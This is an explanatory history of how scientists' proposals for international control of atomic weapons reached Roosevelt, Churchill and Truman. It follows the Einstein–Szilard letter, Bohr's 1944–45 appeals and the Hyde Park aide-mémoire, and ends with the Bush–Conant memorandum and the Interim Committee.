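# How scientists' proposals on international control of dangerous technology reach heads of government

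## What international control is, and how a scientist's proposal reaches a leader

International control of a dangerous technology means limiting it in all participating states, through rules or an international body, and checking that those states comply. Since 1943 scientists have tried to persuade presidents and prime ministers to adopt it, first for nuclear weapons, then for biological weapons and missile defences, and now for advanced AI. Because scientists cannot enact such a scheme themselves, someone has to take the proposal to a person who can, and it may be dropped, weakened or changed before it gets there.

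In the 1940s the usual phrase was "the international control of atomic energy". Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) review the nuclear diplomacy of 1944 to 1951 in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. They explain the phrase as effective regulation of atomic weapons, and of the science and technology behind them, through agreements between states or an international organisation. Plans that fit this description differ greatly in what they require a state to give up.

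### Three forms of control

The simplest form of international control is a ban, in which states promise not to make or keep a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a ban with no inspectorate, so a state that suspects another of cheating can do little more than ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Verification, the methods parties use to check that others comply, is therefore weak.

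A ban suits a technology that nobody wants except for its dangerous use. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the people who first faced the problem of controlling atomic energy saw both great promise and great danger in it, and they ruled out an outright ban because it would have given up the benefits.

A licensing or inspection regime allows the activity under conditions. States declare their plants and materials, and an international body grants permission or sends inspectors to check the declarations against what they find. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear plants this way. Inspectors have to spot a small diversion inside a large, legitimate industry, and because the state still owns the plant, it keeps the machinery if it expels them.

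International ownership is meant to remove that difficulty. An international body owns and runs the dangerous parts of the activity (in the nuclear case, the mines and the plants that make bomb material) and leaves the harmless parts to states and companies. Any national plant of the dangerous kind is then a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. States must give up a lot under this arrangement, above all the state that is ahead, which must hand over its lead.

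### Why the proposal has to reach a head of government

Physicists first tried to restrain nuclear research across borders without involving governments. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, had realised in 1933 that if a neutron split an atom and the atom released two more neutrons, the process could sustain a chain reaction. After German chemists split uranium, he wanted to keep the follow-up results from Germany. As Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences*, he wrote in February 1939 to Frédéric Joliot, the leading nuclear physicist in France, proposing that physicists in England, France and America discuss such results only in private. Smyth records in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history of the bomb project, that leading American and British physicists agreed and Joliot refused. Joliot's group published in *Nature* in March. Enrico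 Fermi, who was working on the same problem at Columbia University in New York, then saw no reason to withhold results, and the Columbia results were published too.

Voluntary censorship worked inside the United States from 1940, according to Smyth, but nothing held physicists from several countries to a common rule, and nobody could have compelled Joliot to follow one.

A head of government can commit the state, though an American president needs the Senate's consent to a treaty. He can also overrule a ministry that wants the weapon or distrusts the other countries involved, whereas a minister cannot overrule his colleagues. And he can approach a rival leader. The United Nations set up its commission on atomic energy in January 1946. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Stalin had agreed to the idea the month before.

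Zaidi and Dafoe find that nuclear policy in these years came mostly from muddling through rather than strategy, and was shaped largely by short-term aims, domestic politics and poor information. A hearing with the president brings a proposal into that process but guarantees little else.

### The channels

A channel is the route, through people, papers or committees, by which a proposal gets from scientists to a head of government. The main types differ in speed, secrecy and how much weight they add to the message. The entries below describe tendencies, and a determined leader or a stubborn official can make any channel work differently.

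| Channel | How it works | Speed | Secrecy | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal intermediary | A friend or unofficial adviser of the leader carries the proposal, summarises it or arranges a hearing | Fast once the leader grants the time | High | Rests on the friendship and on the scientist's fame |
| Minister | A member of the government takes the proposal up as official business | Moves at the pace of the ministry | High | Strong, if the minister's own department gains by it |
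| Standing advisory body | A permanent committee of experts has a formal right to advise the leader, as the US President's Science Advisory Committee had from 1957 to 1973 | Fast on questions the leader already cares about | High | Formal, but dependent on the leader's favour |
| Scientific assessment | Appointed experts summarise the evidence for governments, usually without recommending a policy | Slow, often a year or more | Usually none | Strong on the facts, silent on what to do |
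| Unofficial dialogue (Track II) | Experts of different countries talk without formally representing their governments | Slow | Moderate | Weak at home, but informed about the other side |
| Public appeal | Scientists publish an open letter, a petition or articles | Fast to publish, uncertain in effect | None | Rests on the signatories' names and on public opinion |

Secrecy largely determines which of these routes a scientist can use. People inside a secret weapons programme cannot publish an appeal, and an assessment panel without access to the secrets has little to assess. Scientists in such programmes are left with intermediaries, ministers and committees, where a handful of people decide who gets heard. Going public avoids those gatekeepers, but Zaidi and Dafoe consider the public poorly informed and open to manipulation, as well as an important source of support for cooperation.

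A proposal for international control is worthless if the rival state will not accept it. Through unofficial dialogue, experts who have talked to their foreign counterparts can give the leader some idea of whether it will be accepted before he commits himself, which the domestic channels cannot do.

### Five steps at which a proposal can fail

First, the proposal has to reach the leader. It also has to arrive undistorted, since each person who shortens or simplifies it may drop the condition on which the rest depends. Researchers have measured some of this loss. The leader then has to understand the proposal well enough to know what he would be agreeing to. It has to outweigh contrary technical advice from other scientists or officials. Finally, the leader's government has to carry it out, and for international control, foreign governments must do so too.

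These failures look similar from outside, since a president who does nothing may never have seen the paper, or may have read it carefully and believed his generals instead. But they need different remedies. A better-connected friend can't help a scientist whose proposal the president has already understood and rejected. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr got his concerns about a nuclear arms race to both Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, so his appeals failed after reaching the two leaders.

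### The Einstein–Szilard letter of August 1939

The best-known message from scientists to a head of government is the letter that Albert Einstein signed, and Szilard largely drafted, to President Franklin Roosevelt. They asked for research, not international control, which in August 1939 would have meant an agreement with Hitler's government, the one they feared. The letter belongs here because participants left detailed accounts of how it reached Roosevelt, and because the request was easy to grant. Roosevelt could approve it alone, at small cost, and it promised his country an advantage, none of which is true of a proposal for control.

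The physicists had tried the Navy first. In March 1939 Fermi explained the possibilities of uranium to a Navy committee, which asked to be kept informed and did nothing more. Szilard credits fellow physicist Eugene Wigner with the telephone call that arranged the meeting, while Smyth credits George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia. In July Szilard asked a Navy adviser for money and learned that the Navy had almost no way to support such work.

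By then Szilard and Wigner also worried that Germany might buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. They went to Einstein because he knew the Queen of the Belgians. Einstein preferred to write to a Belgian minister, and Wigner thought the State Department should have two weeks to object. Szilard felt uneasy about the plan because, as he said later, "We did not know our way around in America," and he looked for somebody who did.

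The economist Gustav Stolper, a fellow refugee, sent Szilard to Alexander Sachs. Sachs was economic adviser to the Lehman Corporation, an investment company, and had worked for Roosevelt's New Deal. He told Szilard that the government departments would be useless and that the matter belonged in the White House. He offered to deliver a letter to the president himself if Einstein would write one. Szilard chose Sachs for this access, since Sachs had no expertise in physics. Einstein contributed his reputation. According to the FDR Library's *Einstein Letter* (2011), he was famous for his expertise and already had a personal relationship with the Roosevelts.

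Sachs also contributed to the text. According to Not Even Past, a history website, the last two drafts followed discussions with him. Szilard was unsure how much nuclear physics a president would read, so he gave Einstein a short version and a long one. Einstein signed the long one, which is dated 2 August.

Einstein's letter to Roosevelt was cautious. According to the Library of Congress's *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020), it said that a chain reaction in uranium seemed almost certain in the immediate future and might lead to bombs, though these might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to be carried into a port by boat. It added that the United States lacked good uranium ore and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The letter asked Roosevelt to help find funds and to appoint someone to keep the government in contact with the physicists.

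Szilard gave the letter to Sachs in mid-August, but Sachs did not see Roosevelt until 11 October, eight weeks later. Sachs was afraid that a paper sent in the ordinary way would go unread. National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) quotes his view that public figures were "punch-drunk with printer's ink", and that the president needed to hear the matter explained at length. Then war broke out in Europe, and Sachs could not get an appointment. Szilard, Wigner and a third physicist, Edward Teller, decided to give him two more weeks before trying another route to the White House. OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a US Department of Energy history, attributes the delay to Roosevelt, stating that he took over two months to see Sachs after receiving the letter. That can hardly be right, since Sachs still had the letter.

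Accounts differ on what Roosevelt heard when Sachs brought him Einstein's letter. The Library of Congress says Sachs read him the letter and added comments. OSTI says Sachs read from his own cover letter and briefed the president on Einstein's main points. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Sachs gave his own summary instead of reading the letter, starting with nuclear power and medicine before turning to bombs. In the last two accounts Roosevelt mostly heard Sachs's own words, which fits Sachs's view that no scientist could sell the idea to the president. Roosevelt did receive the papers, and in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (1939) he thanked Einstein for the letter and its "most interesting and important enclosure".

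Sachs's summary persuaded Roosevelt. In the museum's version, Roosevelt replied that the point was to see that the Nazis "don't blow us up" and called in an aide to take action. According to OSTI, he was noncommittal at first and worried about the money, but agreed over breakfast the next morning. In both accounts he had grasped one consideration, the German threat, which was enough for a decision to look into uranium. To decide on inspection or shared ownership, he would have needed to understand the details, because they determine what is being proposed.

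Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, with one officer each from the Army and the Navy. The rival advice came out in this committee, where the president did not hear it. At the first meeting, on 21 October, Teller relayed the view of an absent physicist, Merle Tuve, that spending more than $15,000 on the research would be inadvisable. The Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, thought it naive to expect a new explosive to make much difference. He said that it usually took two wars to find out whether a weapon was any good, and that morale won wars in the end. Wigner replied that, if so, perhaps somebody should cut the Army's budget. Adamson then told the physicists they could have the $2,000 Szilard had named for graphite, and that some further experiments might bring the total to $6,000.

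On 1 November the committee reported to Roosevelt that both atomic power and an atomic bomb were possible, and recommended buying four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. OSTI's *S1 Committee* adds that the oxide purchase was to wait for the first experiments. In February 1940 Briggs reported that the $6,000 had been transferred. In the meantime the physicists heard nothing, and Szilard calls it "an incredible fact" that nobody in the United States ran any experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium from the end of June 1939 until the spring of 1940. Einstein and Sachs had to write again in March. Roosevelt replied by suggesting another committee meeting. When Sachs telephoned Briggs about it, Briggs at first meant to leave out Szilard and Fermi because the matter was secret.

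The letter got the government to form a committee, so the common claim that it led to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, is only loosely true. By Smyth's figures, the government had approved about $300,000 for uranium work by November 1941, while a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million. The large commitment came through Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office. In the autumn of 1941 he took Britain's more optimistic findings to Roosevelt in person, and the president agreed to broaden the programme and pay for it from a special source. Bush, unlike Sachs, had an organisation to carry out what the president approved.

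## 1943–1945: Niels Bohr's appeals to Roosevelt and Churchill

Early in 1943, Niels Bohr turned down a secret invitation to work in Britain because he believed that nobody could build an atomic bomb before the war ended. In late September he had to escape from occupied Denmark to Sweden, along with thousands of other Danes of Jewish descent. The British repeated the invitation, and he accepted. Aaserud writes in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* that a briefing by officials in London convinced Bohr at once that a bomb might be ready within months. He joined the project as a member of the British team and began to worry about what would happen after the war.

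Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union, then their ally, about the bomb before they used it, and to open talks on controlling it. Either Roosevelt or Churchill could block this, because they had promised each other at Quebec in August 1943 that neither country would reveal anything about the bomb to a third without the other's consent (US Department of Energy, *First Steps Toward International Control*).

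### The memorandum of July 1944

Bohr made his case most fully in a memorandum for Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944. He later published long passages of it in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). The memorandum's argument is fairly simple, though the prose is slow and winding.

Bohr argued that the lead in atomic weapons would not last. The project was enormous, but it had taken less effort than one might have expected, and physicists kept finding easier ways to make the explosive material and strengthen its effects, so other countries could follow. In a September 1944 letter to Roosevelt, which a Soviet physics journal printed in *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985), Bohr added that physicists everywhere had known the principles since before the war, and that all the great victorious nations would gain Germany's expertise. He warned that any advantage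 would be temporary and might be followed by "a perpetual menace to human security".

Bohr thought ordinary treaty promises would not remove that menace. To rule out a secret arms race, states would have to exchange information and open their industry and military preparations to one another. No government would agree to this without a guarantee of its own safety in return. Bohr believed the danger was great enough to make such an agreement attractive, and that governments would find it easier to trust one another on other matters once they had made it.

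Bohr argued that the side with the lead had to speak first, before the weapon was finished. The Allies, he said, could find out whether their partners were sincere only by raising the question of what each would concede. He did not think this would have to interfere with the bomb's immediate military purpose. He suggested that scientists who had known one another before the war might make the first, non-committal contact.

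The published passages refer to the powers whose cooperation would decide the fate of later generations, but never name the Soviet Union. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where physicists designed the bomb, put the proposal more bluntly in lectures that The New York Review of Books printed in shortened form. He said that someone with Roosevelt's authority should talk to Stalin, or to someone with Stalin's authority, about the future and the need for an open world.

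The obvious weakness in Bohr's proposal was that Stalin's government was about the least likely in the world to open its factories to foreigners. Oppenheimer says Bohr understood this and hoped that the offer of scientific and industrial cooperation might change the character of Soviet policy. Nobody can say whether it would have, but Bohr's case for asking early does not depend on knowing, since the Allies would also have learned something from a refusal.

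### Two routes to two leaders

In London Bohr's main contact was Sir John Anderson, Chancellor of the Exchequer and the minister in charge of the British atomic project. Anderson had done postgraduate work on the chemistry of uranium, so he needed little persuading that the weapon was something new. In *Britain and Hiroshima*, a study of the British archives, Hymans (2009) argues that Anderson set Bohr thinking about international control, not the reverse. His evidence is Bohr's letter to Anderson of 16 February 1944, which says that such problems had been continually on Bohr's mind since Anderson told him of his concern. This evidence is weak, because Bohr may well have credited the minister out of courtesy, but it does show that Anderson was already worried when they spoke.

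Bohr then went to the United States and spent the first weeks of 1944 at Los Alamos. Lord Halifax, the British ambassador in Washington, took charge of the political side of his visit. Bohr was eager to speak to Roosevelt directly but agreed to let Halifax guide him. In February Halifax told Anderson that he and his deputy, Sir Ronald Campbell, had needed "a lot of work" to understand clearly how Bohr thought. Halifax still believed that the prime minister should consider Bohr's ideas urgently.

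Bohr reached Roosevelt through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and close adviser to the president, whom Bohr already knew. Frankfurter had no clearance for the project, but when he showed that he knew of it, Bohr told him how he thought the Allies should prepare for the post-war situation. Frankfurter took this to Roosevelt and told Bohr that the president was as impressed as Frankfurter was. He also gave Bohr a message telling Churchill that Roosevelt wanted to discuss the matter with him. Anderson and Halifax then arranged for Bohr to travel to England.

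Meanwhile, Anderson had appealed directly to Churchill. In a minute of 21 March 1944, he wrote that in the long run the world could have either international control or a nuclear arms race between the Anglo-Americans and the Soviets, and that he was convinced control was better. He asked Churchill to brief the War Cabinet, the service ministers and the Chiefs of Staff, and to have the Foreign Secretary organise a committee to study the prospects. He also cautiously raised the idea of inviting the Russians to help shape the scheme. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, fully backed the minute. Churchill rejected it, writing "What can they do about it?" beside the request to inform more people. Anderson tried again on 27 April and got the same answer.

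When Bohr reached London in April, he found a letter from Peter Kapitza, a Soviet physicist who had worked for years in Cambridge until the Soviet authorities stopped him from leaving the Soviet Union in 1934. Kapitza invited Bohr to come and work there. Bohr reported the letter to the British secret service, and they agreed that it might be a veiled invitation to join a Soviet bomb project. Together they wrote a reply in which Bohr politely declined, saying that he was preparing for scientific cooperation after the war. The contact later counted against him, even though he had taken great care over security.

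After Churchill's two refusals, Anderson and his colleagues decided to send Bohr in person, apparently hoping his fame would persuade Churchill after a minister's minute had failed. Jan Smuts, the South African prime minister and a confidant of Churchill's, wrote on Bohr's behalf. So did Sir Henry Dale, president of the Royal Society, whose letter Cherwell delivered by hand. On 11 May Dale warned Cherwell that Bohr's "mild, philosophical vagueness of expression, and his inarticulate whisper" might prevent Churchill from understanding him. Dale meant to make Bohr write a short, clear summary, and suggested that Cherwell pass it on in advance.

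### Churchill, 16 May 1944

Churchill saw Bohr and Cherwell for half an hour, three weeks before the Normandy landings. According to Hymans, Churchill kept interrupting Bohr to talk to Cherwell about unrelated matters. Aaserud doubts that Churchill let Bohr explain himself fully. Oppenheimer, who was not there, described Churchill and Cherwell bickering while Bohr could hardly speak. When Bohr asked at the end if he could send a letter, Churchill said he would be honoured to have one, "but not about politics". Bohr later said, "He scolded us like two schoolboys." Hymans takes both remarks from a modern history rather than from minutes of the meeting, so this account of the meeting relies mainly on what Bohr told people afterwards.

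Oppenheimer blames Cherwell for doing nothing to prepare Churchill. Hymans thinks Cherwell accompanied Bohr to show that Bohr was not speaking only for himself. Hymans is probably right about Cherwell's intentions, since Cherwell had already supported Anderson's minute, but Cherwell may still not have briefed Churchill beforehand.

In *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, dated 22 May, Bohr (1944) gave his view of what had gone wrong. He feared he had given the wrong impression of his confidential conversation in Washington, and said he had never meant to comment on how the statesmen had arranged the joint project. Churchill evidently thought a foreign physicist was meddling in his agreement with Roosevelt. Bohr then passed on a message from "the President's friend" (Frankfurter) that Roosevelt saw both grave dangers and unique opportunities in the project and hoped to find a way to handle it with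 Churchill.

Most of the letter describes laboratories and compares the physicists to alchemists. Bohr observes that the bomb was proving easier to make than expected and that this affects competition and control. But he kept so closely to Churchill's condition that he left out his proposal to approach the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer knew of no reply to the letter.

### Roosevelt, 26 August 1944

In June Anderson won a small concession when Churchill agreed to discuss "the post-war problem" with Roosevelt at their next meeting. Hymans argues that Anderson's group now tried to reach Churchill through Roosevelt, believing that he could not dismiss a request from the president. They let Bohr seek the interview with Roosevelt he had wanted since January. At Frankfurter's suggestion, Bohr wrote the eight-page July memorandum, and Frankfurter forwarded it and got him an appointment. Halifax coached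 Bohr again before the meeting.

Nearly all the favourable evidence about Bohr's meeting with Roosevelt comes from Bohr himself. He told London afterwards that the president had reacted sympathetically, and Oppenheimer remembered Bohr as enormously encouraged. In Aaserud's account, Roosevelt also promised to raise Bohr's ideas with Churchill at Quebec. Bohr did not mention this promise in his letter of thanks, dated 7 September. In it he thanked Roosevelt for talking about his concern over the problem and for saying he would like to see Bohr again. In 1950 Bohr called the meeting "a long conversation". Roosevelt said in September 1944 that he had seen Bohr for a short time and listened to him, though by then he had reason to play down the meeting.

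In the same letter, Bohr again suggested that scientists with pre-war friendships abroad might help governments understand the stakes, and added that they could do so "with entire regard to security". Oppenheimer thought the suggestion may have had unhappy consequences. Roosevelt was about to meet Churchill at Quebec when he received it, and a Soviet physicist had recently written to Bohr.

### The Hyde Park aide-mémoire

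After their second Quebec conference, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, where Churchill stayed from the morning of 18 September until late on the 19th. Roosevelt kept no minutes of their talks, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, so the evidence for what they decided about the bomb is a short paper that both men initialled. Its typed date is the 18th, but on the copy that Churchill later supplied, printed in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, his secretary John Martin wrote "actually 19th" in the margin.

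In the first clause of *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) rejected the suggestion that "the world should be informed" about the atomic bomb project in order to reach an international agreement on its control and use. They wanted the utmost secrecy to continue, and said that when a bomb was ready they might, after mature consideration, use it against Japan. The second clause extended full Anglo-American collaboration beyond the defeat of Japan. In the third and last, they called for enquiries into Bohr's activities and for steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". The official American edition replaces the clause on Bohr with a row of dots.

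On 20 September Churchill wrote to Cherwell that Bohr "ought to be confined", or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Aaserud attributes the suspicion to Bohr's contact with Kapitza and, to a lesser extent, to his having discussed the bomb with Frankfurter. Hymans instead thinks Churchill must have guessed that his own ministers and officials were behind Bohr, and attacked the physicist to avoid an open fight with them. This plausibly explains Churchill's temper, but Hymans has no document to support it, and it does not explain why Roosevelt signed.

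Roosevelt seems to have been genuinely worried about security. On 22 September he called Vannevar Bush, his wartime research director, to the White House, with Cherwell also present. Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, recorded that the president was very much disturbed and wanted to know how much Bohr had learned, whether people trusted him, and how Frankfurter knew anything about the subject. Cherwell and Bush vouched for Bohr, saying he had contributed as a physicist and had brought valuable information about German work. It also came out that he had declined the Russian invitation.

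The next day Cherwell sent Churchill a note defending Bohr, which Halifax and Campbell helped to draft under Anderson's supervision. Bush reported in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about its more secret parts. These efforts kept Bohr out of serious trouble but did not advance his proposal.

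### Why the appeals failed

The most popular explanation for the failure of Bohr's appeals is his way of speaking, which his friends certainly found a problem. It led others to misunderstand what he wanted. The Hyde Park paper rejects telling "the world", but Bohr wanted to approach one government privately. Bush, a capable engineer with every reason to be interested, misunderstood him more seriously. Three days after Hyde Park, he believed that Bohr favoured immediate disclosure, using the bomb to threaten Germany, and a peace that the British and Americans would keep through their control of the weapon. The last of these is close to the opposite of what Bohr had written in July.

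Bohr would hardly have changed Churchill's mind by speaking more clearly, though. Churchill had already rejected the idea twice when Anderson, a colleague he treated almost as an equal, put it to him briefly and bluntly in writing.

The message that Bohr carried from Washington is also open to doubt. It passed by word of mouth from Roosevelt to Frankfurter to Bohr to Churchill, with nothing in writing from the president. In September, Roosevelt told Bush that he had professed ignorance when Frankfurter raised the subject. If that was his attitude throughout, Frankfurter had read far too much into the conversation. But Roosevelt was describing a visit "a few weeks ago", while Frankfurter's message dated from early in the year. And if Roosevelt had discussed a military secret with a judge who had no clearance, he might not have wanted to admit it. Whatever Roosevelt said, Churchill received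 an important diplomatic message from a physicist he did not know, about a subject he regarded as his own.

Bohr made too much of Roosevelt's friendliness. The president encouraged him on 26 August but initialled a rejection about three and a half weeks later. When he met Bush on 22 September, he was agreeable again. He favoured complete exchange with the British after the war, and was glad to hear that Bush was preparing a full public statement for when it ended. He also wondered aloud whether to use the bomb on Japan at all, or only to threaten Japan with it after a full-scale test in America. This may have been a habit of agreeing with whoever was in the room, or a wish to put off every decision. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, and either would have misled a visitor. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was much better placed than Bohr but also found it hard to get through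 to Roosevelt. In another *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush reported Stimson's view that it would be very difficult to hold Roosevelt's attention long enough to give him the reasoned thinking of people who had studied the subject.

Churchill was consistent about secrecy. His deputy, Clement Attlee, said he knew "absolutely nothing" about the bomb when he became prime minister in July 1945. Churchill also refused when Anderson and the Foreign Secretary urged him early in 1945 to offer something to the French, whose scientists held important patents.

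Historians disagree about what Churchill wanted from the secrecy. According to the Department of Energy's history, he envisaged an Anglo-American monopoly that would win the war and then secure the peace. Hymans thinks Churchill barely understood the weapon until 22 July 1945, when he read the full report of the first test. When he approved the British project in 1941, he said he was "quite content with the existing explosives", and in 1945 he took nearly three weeks to answer a question about Britain's consent to the bombing of Japan. Hymans thinks he valued the joint project because it might lead to a union of Britain and the United States.

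Hymans is persuasive about the delays, but he has to explain away a March 1945 draft in which Churchill wrote that even six months' lead would matter in "a show-down with Russia". He attributes the language to Churchill's loathing of de Gaulle and notes that the version Churchill sent left out the strongest claims. The Department of Energy also quotes Churchill warning Bush, before the 1943 agreement, that Germany or Russia might win the race for a weapon of international blackmail. Churchill therefore saw the bomb as more than a bigger explosive, at least some of the time. Either motive required the partnership to stay exclusive, so the difference mattered little for Bohr, whose proposal would have opened it to a third country.

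Hymans shows more convincingly that Churchill's lieutenants shared some of Bohr's concerns. Anderson, Halifax and Cherwell, the three men closest to Churchill on atomic matters, all had doubts about surprising an unprepared world with the bomb. Churchill's scientific adviser was on Bohr's side, so contrary technical advice was not the reason Churchill rejected Bohr. It is less clear how far the lieutenants would have gone. Oppenheimer says that Anderson, Dale, Cherwell and Smuts concluded only that Roosevelt and Churchill should talk about the future when they next met. Aaserud adds that Anderson and Halifax thought it inopportune to back Bohr officially. After Hyde Park they mostly dropped him. When Bohr wanted to return to America in July 1945, the British said they had difficulty finding him a flight, but Anderson had already decided to keep him in London until after the Allies had used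 the bomb.

Bohr may also have approached the wrong American. Bush and James Conant, the chemist who worked with him on the project, were also thinking about international control and had just sent Stimson a memorandum about it. Bush feared that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia, but he did not know how Bohr had met Frankfurter. Conant's biographer James Hershberg thinks Bohr might have had a much warmer hearing if he had briefed Conant first. Hymans agrees, but points out that Churchill insisted on keeping the matter between himself and Roosevelt, so Bohr's British handlers had to try to reach the president directly. This approach got Bohr a hearing but left him with no American official to defend the idea after he had gone.

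### The memorandum of March 1945

On 24 March 1945, shortly before the founding conference of the United Nations opened in San Francisco, Bohr finished a second memorandum for Roosevelt, in which he explained in more detail how control would work. Every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, would have to be open to international control, and all countries would need full access to scientific discoveries. A standing committee of experts, attached to an international security organisation, would follow new developments and recommend changes. The organisation could then decide under what conditions to permit industrial use of atomic energy. Bohr thought inspection was feasible because making the explosive material took special and conspicuous effort.

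Bohr also explained how governments could begin without giving anything away. They need only ask one another what they would do if the known prospects of atomic physics were realized to an extent that called for exceptional action. He warned that they had to ask soon, because once the competition was well advanced, an approach would look like "an attempt at coercion", to which no great nation would submit.

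By then Bohr could not put this to Roosevelt himself. The suspicion raised at Hyde Park had ended his communication with the president, according to Oppenheimer, and he never managed to see Stimson either. Halifax and Frankfurter were still trying to help. On 12 April they were walking in Lafayette Park, across from the White House, discussing the bomb and Bohr's hopes, when Roosevelt died. Oppenheimer did not know whether the president had read the memorandum.

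Bush passed Bohr's papers to Stimson. Roosevelt had not shown any of his advisers the Hyde Park aide-mémoire, and his successor, Harry Truman, knew nothing about it. Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy to find out what the late president had agreed to.

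## 1944–1946: From scientists' memoranda to the Baruch Plan

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had an advantage over Bohr because Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, took them seriously and could speak to the president for them. Physicists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory had no such patron. In 1945 they tried to bypass the officials above them, and when the Army objected, they tried to reach the president through those officials instead. Both groups wanted the president to understand that the American lead would be short and that only international control could prevent an arms race.

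### The Bush–Conant memorandum

Bush and Conant raised the subject with Stimson on 19 September 1944, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history. On 25 September Bush told Stimson that he thought Roosevelt had handled the matter badly. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* the same day, he complained that the president seemed to have settled post-war atomic relations with Churchill without his American advisers, and had thought the matter "only part way through". Stimson urged Bush and Conant to write their own analysis, and they sent it to him on 30 September.

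They estimated that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years, and said that the United States could not keep a monopoly on the raw materials. They also foresaw hydrogen bombs, as Burr (2005) points out in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection of declassified documents. To prevent an arms race, they wanted all countries to exchange scientific information freely under an international organisation, whose inspectors could enter any laboratory, factory or military site in the world. Only manufacturing and military details would stay secret. Their proposal resembled Bohr's ideas but probably owed little to him, since Bush had badly misunderstood those ideas a week earlier.

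Bush also looked for a way to try out such rules. *Biological Warfare* (2012), an article on the history of nuclear secrecy, describes Bush's letter to Conant of 24 October 1944 about the long-term control of biological weapons. The two men could work on that problem openly, and they secretly meant it as a trial for the rules they would recommend for the bomb.

According to the Department of Energy, neither Bush nor Stimson ever forwarded the September proposal to Roosevelt. Bush and Conant had wanted to exchange atomic information to prevent an arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe report that in December Stimson instead advised Roosevelt to give the Soviet Union no such information without a "real quid pro quo", such as liberalizing its regime.

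### Truman's briefing, 25 April 1945

Stimson mentioned the project to Truman soon after Roosevelt's death but did not press him. In his *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* (1945), dated 24 April, he explained that he had held back because the new president was under such pressure, and asked to talk without much further delay. They met the next day, joined by General Groves, who came in by a back door to avoid reporters.

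In the three-page *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), Stimson told Truman that the United States would probably have a bomb within four months but could not expect to remain the only country with one. He warned that scientists in many countries knew parts of the process and that somebody would very probably find cheaper methods, so smaller nations or even groups might one day build a bomb in secret and use it without warning. He expected control to be extremely difficult and to require rights of inspection beyond any that governments had considered. Whether to share the weapon with other countries, and on what terms, had in his view become a primary question of foreign policy.

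Most of this is the scientists' reasoning, which reached Truman almost intact, but their remedy did not. Stimson left open the terms of sharing, which Bush and Conant had tried to settle, and told Truman that a select committee would make recommendations.

Groves's paper was much longer and reached the opposite conclusion. He wrote in his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that if the United States continued to lead in atomic weapons, its future would be much safer and the chances of preserving world peace would greatly increase. Truman therefore heard at the same meeting that the lead could not last and that keeping it would make peace much more likely.

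Truman may not have taken in much of the material. Wellerstein writes in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes, and he finds it hard to imagine anyone digesting so much new material in that time. Groves recalled more than a decade later that Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers," and that Stimson replied that they could not put it more concisely because it was a big project. In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947), Stimson praised the "fine spirit" in which Truman accepted the responsibility, but this compliment to Truman's character is little evidence of how well he understood inspection.

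### The Interim Committee

Stimson formed his committee in early May. He called it "interim" because he had set it up without telling Congress (Byers, 2002, *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*). Bush and Conant sat on the committee with Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and officials from the State and Navy Departments. James Byrnes, a former senior official whom Truman was about to make Secretary of State, attended as the president's personal representative. Four physicists formed a Scientific Panel to advise the committee: Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Karl Compton's brother Arthur, who directed the Chicago laboratory.

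Stimson told the committee that the bomb might be "a Frankenstein which would eat us up" or a means of securing peace. Bush and Conant again recommended free exchange of information within an international organisation. Groves advised against relying on such an arrangement because he thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb.

Groves based his figure partly on his belief that the United States and its allies could buy up nearly all the world's good uranium ore. In September 1944 he predicted that they would control 90 per cent of the high-grade supply by the end of the war. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that he treated this buying programme as a state secret and so did not mention it when he gave his estimates. People who heard the estimates therefore could not examine one of his main assumptions. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima,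 so Bush and Conant's estimate had been much closer.

Byrnes wanted to press on with research and production as fast as possible and to use the American nuclear monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. The committee tentatively sided with him, deciding that the United States should stay ahead in nuclear weapons while seeking political agreements with the Soviet Union.

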